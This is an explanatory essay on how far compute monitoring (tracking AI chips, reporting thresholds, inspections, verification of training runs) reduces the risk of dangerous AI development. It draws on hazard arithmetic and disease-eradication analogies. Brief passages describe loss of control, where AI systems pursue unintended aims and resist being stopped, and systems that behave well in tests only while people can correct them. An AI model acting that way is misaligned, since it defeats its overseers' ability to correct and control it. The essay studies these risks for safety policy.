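# How much compute monitoring reduces the risk of dangerous AI development

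## Computing power, its monitoring, and the race to build AI

Compute monitoring means tracking where AI chips are, who controls them and what they are used for. Developers train and run AI systems on large numbers of these specialised chips, so a government or international body that tracked them might notice a dangerous AI project early enough to stop it. Some governments already license chip exports or require developers to report large projects. More ambitious proposals would put inspectors or tamper-resistant devices in data centers around the world.

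Public data already give a rough picture of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains *AI Data Centers*, a database built from satellite images, permits and company statements, which listed 99 sites in late November 2026. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Even if an inspectorate watched nearly all large AI data centers, the last few per cent of the chips could account for far more than a few per cent of the risk, because anyone planning a forbidden project would look for an unwatched building. Much of the dispute over compute monitoring is therefore about coverage, the share of relevant chips, actors or activities that a measure reaches.

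### Chips, FLOP and training runs

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Chipmakers first developed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers began using them around 2010 to 2012. Both kinds of chip quickly perform simple arithmetic on huge tables of numbers. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

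AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing their specified peak speeds with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from these specifications. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the world's total stock had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

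Four numbers give the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in frontier training. Assume 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

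100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A project with fewer chips can reach the same total compute by running them for longer. The run would take about two and a half years on 10,000 H100s, or six days on all of Colossus 2 at the same utilisation. A monitor therefore has to consider both how many chips a project can gather and how long it can run them unobserved.

Training is the stage in which a model learns from data. It produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Running a model (inference) takes far less hardware per copy than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that inference needs perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands for training. Serving a billion users still takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's compute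 in 2025 was split about equally between research and development and inference, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so an inspector who looked only for one enormous run would miss most of the work that led up to it.

Proposals concentrate on development mainly because running a single copy of a model takes little computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of finished models cannot prevent the worst harms on their own. Copies can be leaked or stolen, after which nobody can reliably find the computers running them. Small-scale use can also cause large-scale harm. One copy could help design a pathogen, and the design would then spread like any other file. Some of the risk also arises inside the developer's company, before any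 customer uses the model.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

The case for monitoring compute depends on its link to what AI systems can do, which has historically been strong. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. As compute has grown, models have improved predictably on their training objectives but less predictably on particular tasks, where performance has sometimes jumped unexpectedly.

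AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these inputs to govern. Their ratings are below, with the finished model included for comparison.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
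| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several members of the group worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would govern. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about those ties healthy in a shorter companion piece, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Readers can check the reasoning behind each rating, though, and most of it holds up.

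AI supercomputers are detectable because they are so large. The 2024 paper's example was a cluster of 20,000 H100s drawing more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling; Colossus 2 now draws 1,246 megawatts. Sites that use this much power need substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Smaller sites are harder to detect. Epoch AI says it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. It also says a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Photographs also can't show which model the chips are training, or for whom.

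Chips are excludable, meaning that their owner can keep others from using them. A chip sits in one place, can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and stops serving a customer when its owner cuts the connection. A published algorithm has none of these features, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Some chips still get past controls. An analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that, in trade records from 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it is indirect evidence.

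Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. Officials can count chips and read their speeds off a data sheet, but nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. Compute is a measure of input, however, and it can mislead about danger. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. A narrow model designed to cause harm and built with that little compute would fall below any threshold meant for frontier systems.

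A few firms handle each step of AI chip production. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Samsung is its main competitor in advanced contract manufacturing. Nvidia leads in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the data center GPU market at over 90%, but that market excludes custom chips such as Google's. When all AI chips are counted, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the computing capacity shipped by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied a little over a fifth, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied the rest.

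Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of their compute from companies like these, which therefore know roughly how many chips each developer is using and when.

New chips are comparatively easy to track because a government coalition can monitor most production of advanced chips through a handful of companies. This will remain true until ASML has a competitor, which would take many years and billions of dollars. Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track, since the manufacturer's records stop at the first buyer and the hardware works for years.

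### The kinds of measure

Reporting rules require developers to tell a government about training runs or chip clusters above a compute threshold, the amount of compute at which a rule starts to apply. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, about a sixth of the example above. Customer checks require cloud providers to identify who is renting large numbers of chips, much as banks must identify their clients. A chip registry records who holds each chip, and location checks test whether the chip is at its registered location. Export licences let a government approve or refuse chip sales abroad. Inspectors visit a data center and compare its hardware and records with what the operator has declared.

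Workload checks go further by identifying what the chips are doing. Some need little access. For example, internet traffic can help distinguish chips that serve users, which exchange data constantly, from chips used for training, which mostly read data stored on site. Caps limit the size of training runs or clusters, either by law or through the hardware itself. One idea is a chip that can make fast connections to only a small number of others, though no such chip existed when Sastry and colleagues wrote about it.

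Export licences and caps restrict what people may do. The other measures produce information, which lowers a risk only if somebody is able and willing to act on it in time. Records of who computes what are also a target for spies, and a body that decides who may use large amounts of compute could abuse that power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some states to resist monitoring because even the location or size of a data center can reveal strategic secrets.

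### The dangers, and why developers race towards them

"Dangerous AI development" covers several different harms. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and people can no longer stop them. Mass-casualty misuse means someone uses a model to kill on a large scale, for instance with a new pathogen. Destabilising military advantage means one state gains a decisive lead through AI, or appears about to, and its rivals respond by sabotaging it, attacking it or recklessly rushing their own AI development. Compute monitoring is better suited to a bid for military dominance, which probably needs a great many chips, than to misuse, which may need only a stolen copy of somebody else's model.

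People disagree about how likely these catastrophes are. None has happened, so there are no past frequencies to estimate from. For loss of control in particular, informed people's estimates range from negligible to likely. Those who consider the risk negligible will think that even thorough monitoring can do little to reduce it.

Even developers who take the danger seriously can face pressure to race. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this the "deployment problem". A developer may be close to building an extremely powerful system and have good reason to think that hasty use could end in global disaster. Moving fast may cause that disaster, but moving slowly lets someone less careful get there first, and they may cause it anyway. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger every runner.

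Developers can end up neglecting safety even if none of them is reckless. Two companies might both prefer to spend another year on testing, but skip it because each knows the other could use the year to pull ahead. Even if careful work took only 10% more effort, one developer out of many that left out the extra work could put everyone in danger. The danger is also hard to measure, because a system that behaves well in tests may do so only while people can correct it. Each developer can therefore believe that its own system is the safer one and that it ought to win the race.

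Monitoring could expose a careless developer to those with the power to stop it. It could also show a careful developer that its rival has really slowed down, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. But that reassurance is limited if inspectors can't see all of the rival's computing power. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs each used between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. If a rival had one million and let inspectors see that 90% of them were idle, the 100,000 they couldn't see would be enough for the 90-day run worked out above.

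## What it means to reduce a risk and what it means to eliminate it

Suppose inspectors find the 100,000 chips that the rival in the last example hid, and shut them down. This makes the world safer, but how long it stays safer depends on whether the rival can buy more chips, whether another country is also hiding chips, and whether inspections end in five years. "Monitoring reduces the risk" could describe any of these outcomes, so the claim needs to be more precise.

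The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. A route is one way in which the harm can come about, such as a secret training run or an accident at a known developer. A measure can have four effects:

1. It reduces a risk if it lowers the hazard but leaves the harm possible. Inspections that catch half of all secret projects do this.
2. It delays a risk if the same hazard arrives later. A chip embargo does this if a reckless government waits three years for the hardware and then carries on exactly as planned.
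3. It closes a route if it makes one way to the harm impossible. If AI chips could connect to only a few others, nobody could assemble them into a giant training cluster, but a thief could still run a stolen model on them.
4. It eliminates a risk if it leaves no route open and none can reopen.

Real measures often mix these effects. The embargo that delays one government may persuade another to give up, which lowers the hazard as well.

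### How a hazard adds up

Surviving ten dangerous years means surviving each of them, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this fact to study the long-run survival of civilisation. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same formula to AI:

P = 1 − exp(−H), where H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards in successive periods, H is their sum (the cumulative hazard), and P is the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point. The term exp(−H) is the chance of getting through every period without the catastrophe. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11%. P is a little lower than H because H includes the hazard from months that would come after a catastrophe.

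Over longer periods the results depend heavily on whether the hazard stays constant or shrinks:

| Yearly hazard | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, constant | 39% | 99% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.5%, constant | 5% | 39% | Approaches 100% |
| 5% at first, halving every year | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A measure that cuts the 5% hazard by nine tenths is very good by most standards. The same risk takes about ten times as long to build up, so a century at 0.5% is about as dangerous as a decade at 5%. But a constant hazard, however small, still makes the catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period, so the measure does not eliminate the risk.

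The halving hazard never reaches zero either, but its sum stays below 0.10, which can be nearly as good as elimination. For about the first twenty years, though, the constant 0.5% hazard has the lower total, so a government that needed protection for only fifteen years should prefer it.

When a hazard falls by a fixed fraction each period, the cumulative hazard over all time is the starting hazard divided by that fraction. A hazard that starts at 5% and halves each period has a cumulative hazard of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10. *What is existential security* quotes a slower case from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the cumulative hazard would again be 0.10, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential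 catastrophe, meaning one that destroys its long-term potential. Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

A hazard that shrinks too slowly can still make catastrophe likely. A 5% annual hazard that falls by a twentieth each year has a cumulative hazard of 1, which gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over all time. If the hazard is instead 5% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only when the cumulative hazard is finite, so in this case catastrophe is eventually certain. However, the risk would take more than 12,000 years to reach 39%, so risk over all time is a poor measure for judging a policy meant to last decades.

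It is unclear whether the hazard from AI would shrink under monitoring. Safety research would reduce it, but falling compute requirements would increase it by making dangerous projects possible on smaller clusters that are harder to find. More broadly, the philosopher David Thorstad examined three arguments that humanity's present danger will give way to lasting safety and, according to an EA Forum summary of his paper, found none of them convincing.

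### When waiting helps

Delaying a danger looks like reducing it if we count risk only up to a fixed date. Suppose the 5% hazard from before lasts ten years whenever it begins. An embargo that postpones the start by five years lowers the risk over the next ten years from 39% to 22%, but the risk over the next fifteen years is 39% with or without the embargo.

People may still value the five extra years for their own sake, but whether the wait also makes them safer depends on the kind of danger they face. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between state and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't depend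 on how long the move takes. The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Bostrom judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of his book.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe technological progress as a series of experiments, each with its own chance of disaster. Stopping before the advanced experiments would avoid their risks, but running them earlier or later would not. On this view, if everyone runs the same experiment in the same way after a pause in AI development, the pause has only delayed the risk.

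AI also carries state risk, because people may misuse a system already in use, or it may act against its developers' intentions. In Gan's model (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), a pause stops the step risk of training stronger systems, while the state risk of existing ones continues. If developers slow down instead of stopping, they still take every risky step, so the total step risk in the model stays the same, but the state risk grows because the journey takes longer.

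Some made-up numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose training a much stronger system carries a one-off 20% chance of catastrophe, after which the danger is over, and existing models carry a 1% chance each month until then. If developers pause for a year and learn nothing, the total risk rises from 20% to 29%. If they spend the year on safety research, the total may fall. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a year of research at the usual rate multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. Applying that factor only to the 20% training risk brings the total to about 18%, slightly lower than with no pause. The research would probably also make existing models safer during the year, which would lower the total further.

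The factor of 0.36 comes from an assumed rate of learning, not a measured one. Gan chose the rate so that a twelve-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that lessons from today's systems carry over to much stronger ones. If they carry over less well, a pause would reduce the risk by less.

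Delay can also reduce risk if safety improves over time regardless of what developers do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example. Let the danger from technology grow as (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time and k sets the pace, and let independent safety efforts multiply that danger by (1 + t)⁻². With k = ½, the resulting hazard falls fast enough that its cumulative total is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of lasting survival. With k = 1½, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. Slowing the technology while safety efforts continue can therefore make a very large difference. They also warn that slowing everything, including safety efforts, has no such benefit and can be harmful. For example, a world sent back to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

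### What counts as the risk

If inspectors under a treaty watched every declared data center and reliably stopped any training run above a threshold, the treaty would eliminate the risk of a large run in those data centers for as long as it held. It would only reduce the overall risk of a large run, because somebody may have hidden chips. It would reduce the risk of dangerous AI even less, because that risk also includes stolen copies of existing models and small systems built for a narrow, harmful purpose.

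Whether a measure counts as eliminating a risk depends on how people describe the risk, and almost any measure counts if the description is narrow enough. The fair test is to name the harm that people fear, without mentioning the means or the place, and then ask what routes to it remain. The risk would then be "an AI system kills a million people", not "an unlicensed run takes place in a registered facility", which specifies both a means and a place.

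Public health agencies have also stretched the word "elimination". In 1997 the World Health Organization listed leprosy, Chagas disease and onchocerciasis (river blindness) as candidates for elimination "as public health problems". The Carter Center, a charity that fights neglected diseases, has published definitions that class such a target as an arbitrary level of control. The target for leprosy was less than one case per 10,000 people, so officials in a country of 50 million could announce success with almost 5,000 people still ill. That might be a considerable achievement, but it would count as a reduction under the definitions above.

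### When no single measure is enough

Several measures together can eliminate a risk that none of them would eliminate alone. Suppose there are two independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of leading to it. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the risk is 19%. Closing one route reduces the risk to 10%, and closing the other as well reduces it to zero. It would be a mistake to credit the whole result to the second measure, which would have left a 10% risk on its own.

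When there are more routes, closing the first few reduces the total risk by less. Ten independent routes of 10% each give a combined risk of 65%. Closing one of them removes only about four percentage points, while closing the last one removes ten. Reductions in hazard follow the same pattern. In Gan's scenario, where unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, halving the cumulative hazard would lower that chance to 50%, and removing the other half would lower it to zero. A critic who tests each measure separately, with everything else unchanged, could therefore reject every measure in a package that works as a whole.

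That argument is easy to misuse. It supports a measure only if the rest of the package exists or is likely to, and anyone making the argument has to specify what the rest is. The arithmetic also holds only if closing one route leaves the risk from the others unchanged. If people who lose the first route turn to the second and raise its risk from 10% to 15%, closing the first route cuts the total risk from 19% to 15% rather than to 10%.

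A disease must meet several conditions before epidemiologists call it eradicable. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) lists a way to interrupt transmission, a test sensitive enough to find the remaining cases, and the absence of any reservoir outside humans. Influenza does not qualify because other species carry it. In 1993, an international task force assessed more than 80 candidate diseases and found six that humanity could eradicate. Hidden chips would undermine a ban on large training runs in the same way that infected animals undermine a vaccination campaign. Even if inspectors did everything right at the sites they knew about, the danger could return from elsewhere.

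### Eliminations that need upkeep

Some eliminations hold only while a condition holds. Health experts met this problem at the Dahlem Workshop in Berlin in March 1997, and their answer was to grade interventions partly by whether work can stop afterwards. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets out their terms:

| Term | Result | Must the work continue? | Example |
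|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease at a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | No infections in a defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | No | None |

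Elimination as defined at the start of this section is closest to what epidemiologists call eradication. They use "elimination" for something local that takes constant work to maintain. A country without measles, for example, still has to vaccinate because a traveller can bring the virus back. According to a report published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the word caused enough trouble that a conference group proposed replacing it with "regional eradication". Under the proposal, a region could end its control measures only once there was no risk of importing the disease.

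AI monitoring looks more like measles vaccination, which has to continue to keep the disease from returning, than like the eradication of smallpox. Published algorithms and copied models would remain available during a ban, so even one that worked perfectly for twenty years could fail soon after the inspectors left. A claim that monitoring had eliminated the risk would therefore be accurate only with a condition attached, such as "while inspectors have access and no undeclared factory makes AI chips".

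Even if inspectors stay, the condition may stop holding. Gan points out that computing power would keep growing during a pause that everyone obeyed, so with each month a cheat could reach the frozen frontier faster and its rival would have less time to respond. In his example, which relies on assumed payoffs and costs, a voluntary agreement can hold for 18.9 months, after which deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth. Inspectors may also have to cover more compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they may need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers if technology develops favourably, but that they will more likely have to watch much more compute over time.

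CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which ranks five kinds of workplace protection, offers another way to judge how much upkeep a measure needs. The top level, elimination, removes the danger at its source, as when a factory stops using a toxic chemical. Below it, in order, are substitution with something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and protective equipment. The upper levels rank higher because they depend less on what people do each day, whereas administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

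In CDC's hierarchy of controls, not building a dangerous system is elimination. A tamper-resistant limit inside a chip is an engineering control, and a duty to report training runs is an administrative control, which works only while developers comply and officials read the reports. Factory workers generally want to avoid being poisoned, but a government in an AI race may want to defeat the controls, which weakens the analogy with workplace safety. CDC says good engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them, and of the requirements it lists, this one matters most for compute monitoring. CDC also warns that a substitute can create new dangers, and a switch from a few huge, visible training runs to many small ones could do so.

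### Whether zero is worth asking for

Many people who work on safety would object that no risk ever reaches zero, so nothing counts as eliminated. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* quotes the view that "you can't eliminate every hazard", even though elimination is the first control in the hierarchy. Smallpox has been eradicated, but laboratories still hold the virus, which is why the Dahlem table has no example of extinction. Ord calls zero existential risk "an impossible target" and thinks that attempts to reach it may backfire. Dowdle cautions that eradication campaigns cost more in the short term and can draw money and staff away from equally serious problems.

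The objection is right that closing a route does not reduce its risk to literally zero. A route counts as closed when nobody could use it with any means they are likely to have, and that judgement about people and technology may be wrong. A small constant risk also need not prove fatal if the danger eventually ends. *What is existential security* gives the extreme example of a yearly risk of 1 in 100 trillion lasting for the trillion years until the last stars might die, which adds up to a total risk of about 1%.

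Even if no measure ever brings the hazard to zero, people can still judge from a measure's class how long they can rely on it. Ord suggests that humanity set a risk budget, a limit on the total risk it will accept over its future. Suppose the budget for AI catastrophe is 5%. A constant hazard of 5% a year uses it up in about one year, and a constant 0.5% does so in about ten. A hazard that starts at 2.5% and halves every year never uses it up. Pure delay only postpones the date when people start to use the budget.

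Reducing the risk can be good enough if the reduction is needed only for a short time. If monitoring held the risk at 0.5% a year and researchers needed ten years to learn how to build advanced AI safely, the total risk over that decade would be about 5%. If they needed a hundred years, the total would be 39%.

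## Partial and complete coverage of computing power

Monitoring reduces risk only from the activities it reaches, and a single coverage percentage rarely shows which activities those are. A treaty body could truthfully report covering 95% of the world's AI chips even if it left out a major power, never checked what the chips were being used for, and ignored the kinds of work most likely to cause harm.

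### What coverage can be a share of

The easiest kind of coverage to picture is the share of the world's chips that officials have registered, ideally weighted by speed. This share depends on which chips count. US export controls, for example, apply only to certain chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. The share also depends on whether the world total includes chips that haven't been switched on yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. A registry of working data centers could therefore miss several million H100-equivalents in warehouses and unfinished buildings.

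Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An agreement that every company outside China joined would cover almost 95% of that compute, but it would not reassure an American government whose main worry was a Chinese project.

Coverage also depends on which companies inspectors watch. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Watching only them would therefore miss most of it, while watching the five largest owners would cover 71%. These shares can change quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles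 in two and a half years.

Coverage of uses is the share of the chips' work that somebody has verified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. For declared uses, a verifier confirms that the developer produced the models and their outputs as claimed, and that they have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier confirms that all work in known data centers is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

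Gaps in registration and verification add up. Suppose a treaty body registers 95% of the world's chips and verifies 90% of the work done on them. It then checks 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the world's AI computing and leaves 14.5% unchecked. Unregistered chips account for 5 percentage points of that gap and registered chips for the other 9.5, so about two thirds of the unchecked work happens at sites the inspectors already know about.

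The danger of those 9.5 points depends on how they are spread. If inspectors fully verify nine sites out of ten and skip the tenth, whole data centers can be used to break the rules. If they verify 90% of the hours at every site, each operator has only a little unverified time, but a large site can do a lot of computing in that time. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the unverified tenth of a year, two and a half times the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes "compute accounting", in which a data center has to show that the absolute number of unverified chip-hours, rather than their percentage, is too small for a violation.

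Finally, coverage can mean the share of dangerous activities that are monitored. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that it does not intrude on smaller work. It would not cover a thief running a stolen model on a few dozen chips. The researchers also warn that a state can perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

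### Three problems that complete coverage has to solve

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any place with enough computing capacity to violate an agreement must be under control. The two researchers, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, split the task into three problems and give a test of success for each:

| Problem | Test of success |
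|---|---|
| Keeping monitored chips from being misused | No monitored facility violates the agreement |
| Keeping new chips from escaping | All new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities |
| Finding hidden chips | Inspectors detect all existing chips above the threshold and bring them into monitored facilities |

Chips are "above the threshold" if together they have enough computing power for a violation. A single chip in a university laboratory would not matter unless somebody could combine it with many others.

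Most existing chips would come under control when countries signed the agreement and declared them. Tracking new chips would then make the search for hidden ones much easier. If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would only have to find those already hidden when the agreement began, which would eventually wear out. The search would have to continue indefinitely if new chips kept evading tracking, because they would replenish the hidden stock.

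Koopmanschap and Barten expect known methods could solve the first two problems in the table today. Operators would gather chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors could cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Officials would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation, refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and halt production at any factory they could not track. Hidden chips are the hardest problem, because a small data center looks much like any other building. If inspectors can't find these chips, they can monitor only the compute that each party discloses. Yet two of the eight proposals the researchers compared included none of the measures they list for finding hidden chips.

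Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism about the first two problems depends on drastic fallbacks, namely turning off the data centers and closing the chip factories. Almost any monitoring scheme works if the authorities are willing to take these steps, but governments might well refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

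### What open sources reveal about the world's chips

Nobody needs a treaty to start counting. Using public information, Epoch AI has estimated how many chips exist, who owns them and where many of them are:

| What Epoch AI has estimated | Amount | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold by the end of 2025 | About 20.2 million H100-equivalents | Which chips are running |
| Compute traced to a particular company | 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or 78% of the total | The building, the user and the work |
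| Compute located by December 2026 | 46% of what is deployed worldwide | Sometimes the user, and usually the work |

Koopmanschap and Barten give a much lower figure for located compute, 15% of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". These are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since the number matches Epoch AI's total in that unit. The 15% comes from an earlier count, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same 2.5 million would be about 12% of 20.2 million.

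The increase to 46% shows how much a small research group can find without any power to inspect sites. The database still consists mostly of American sites, although Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad to make it more balanced. One foreign site is a Huawei data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

Chips can be attributed to an owner without anyone monitoring them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* allocates chip sales to companies using financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports, but it does not follow individual chips. It counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. If a firm moved 10,000 of its chips into an undeclared building, its total in the estimate would stay the same.

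About 4.5 million H100-equivalents have no named owner. Of these, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a single group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this computing power, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

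The limit is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the assumption that only unknown owners hide chips. A government planning a secret project could use chips that a well-known company had bought openly. The accounts are also too imprecise to support the limit, because they contained an error about as large as the limit itself. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected this error, which had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

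Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Its ownership figures left out smuggled chips until 30 April 2026, when it added an estimate of them. Even 100,000 H100s would be only half a per cent of the world total, and the 90% confidence intervals for most of Epoch AI's sales figures span a factor of about two, so a cluster of that size could easily be missing from the accounts without anybody noticing.

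### Why the largest hidden cluster matters more than the percentage

Imagine that inspectors have found 99% of the world's compute. The missing 1% of 20.2 million is 202,000 H100-equivalents. If one project controls all of it and runs it as a single cluster of H100s for 180 days (15.552 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the result is:

202,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15,552,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

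If the same chips were split into 202 separate groups of 1,000, coverage would still be 99%, but each group could perform only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Although the groups together would do as much arithmetic as the single cluster, no one model could be trained with more than a two-hundredth of it.

These totals use the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as in the earlier examples. With more precise 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The totals are then about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the pooled cluster and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each small group, and the ratio between them is the same.

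Turning the calculation around gives the number of hidden chips that would be too many. With the same assumptions and 8-bit arithmetic, the answer depends on the limit that inspectors are trying to enforce:

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 180 days | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 81 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 810 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,100 | 0.04% |
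| 10²⁷ FLOP | 81,000 | 0.4% |

Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and one above 10²⁴. Under the highest limit, inspectors could overlook tens of thousands of chips and still prevent a 180-day training run from exceeding it. A single undiscovered site the size of Huawei's in Hohhot would be just about enough to exceed that limit. Under the lowest limit, a violator would need only 81 chips, which would fit in a shipping container.

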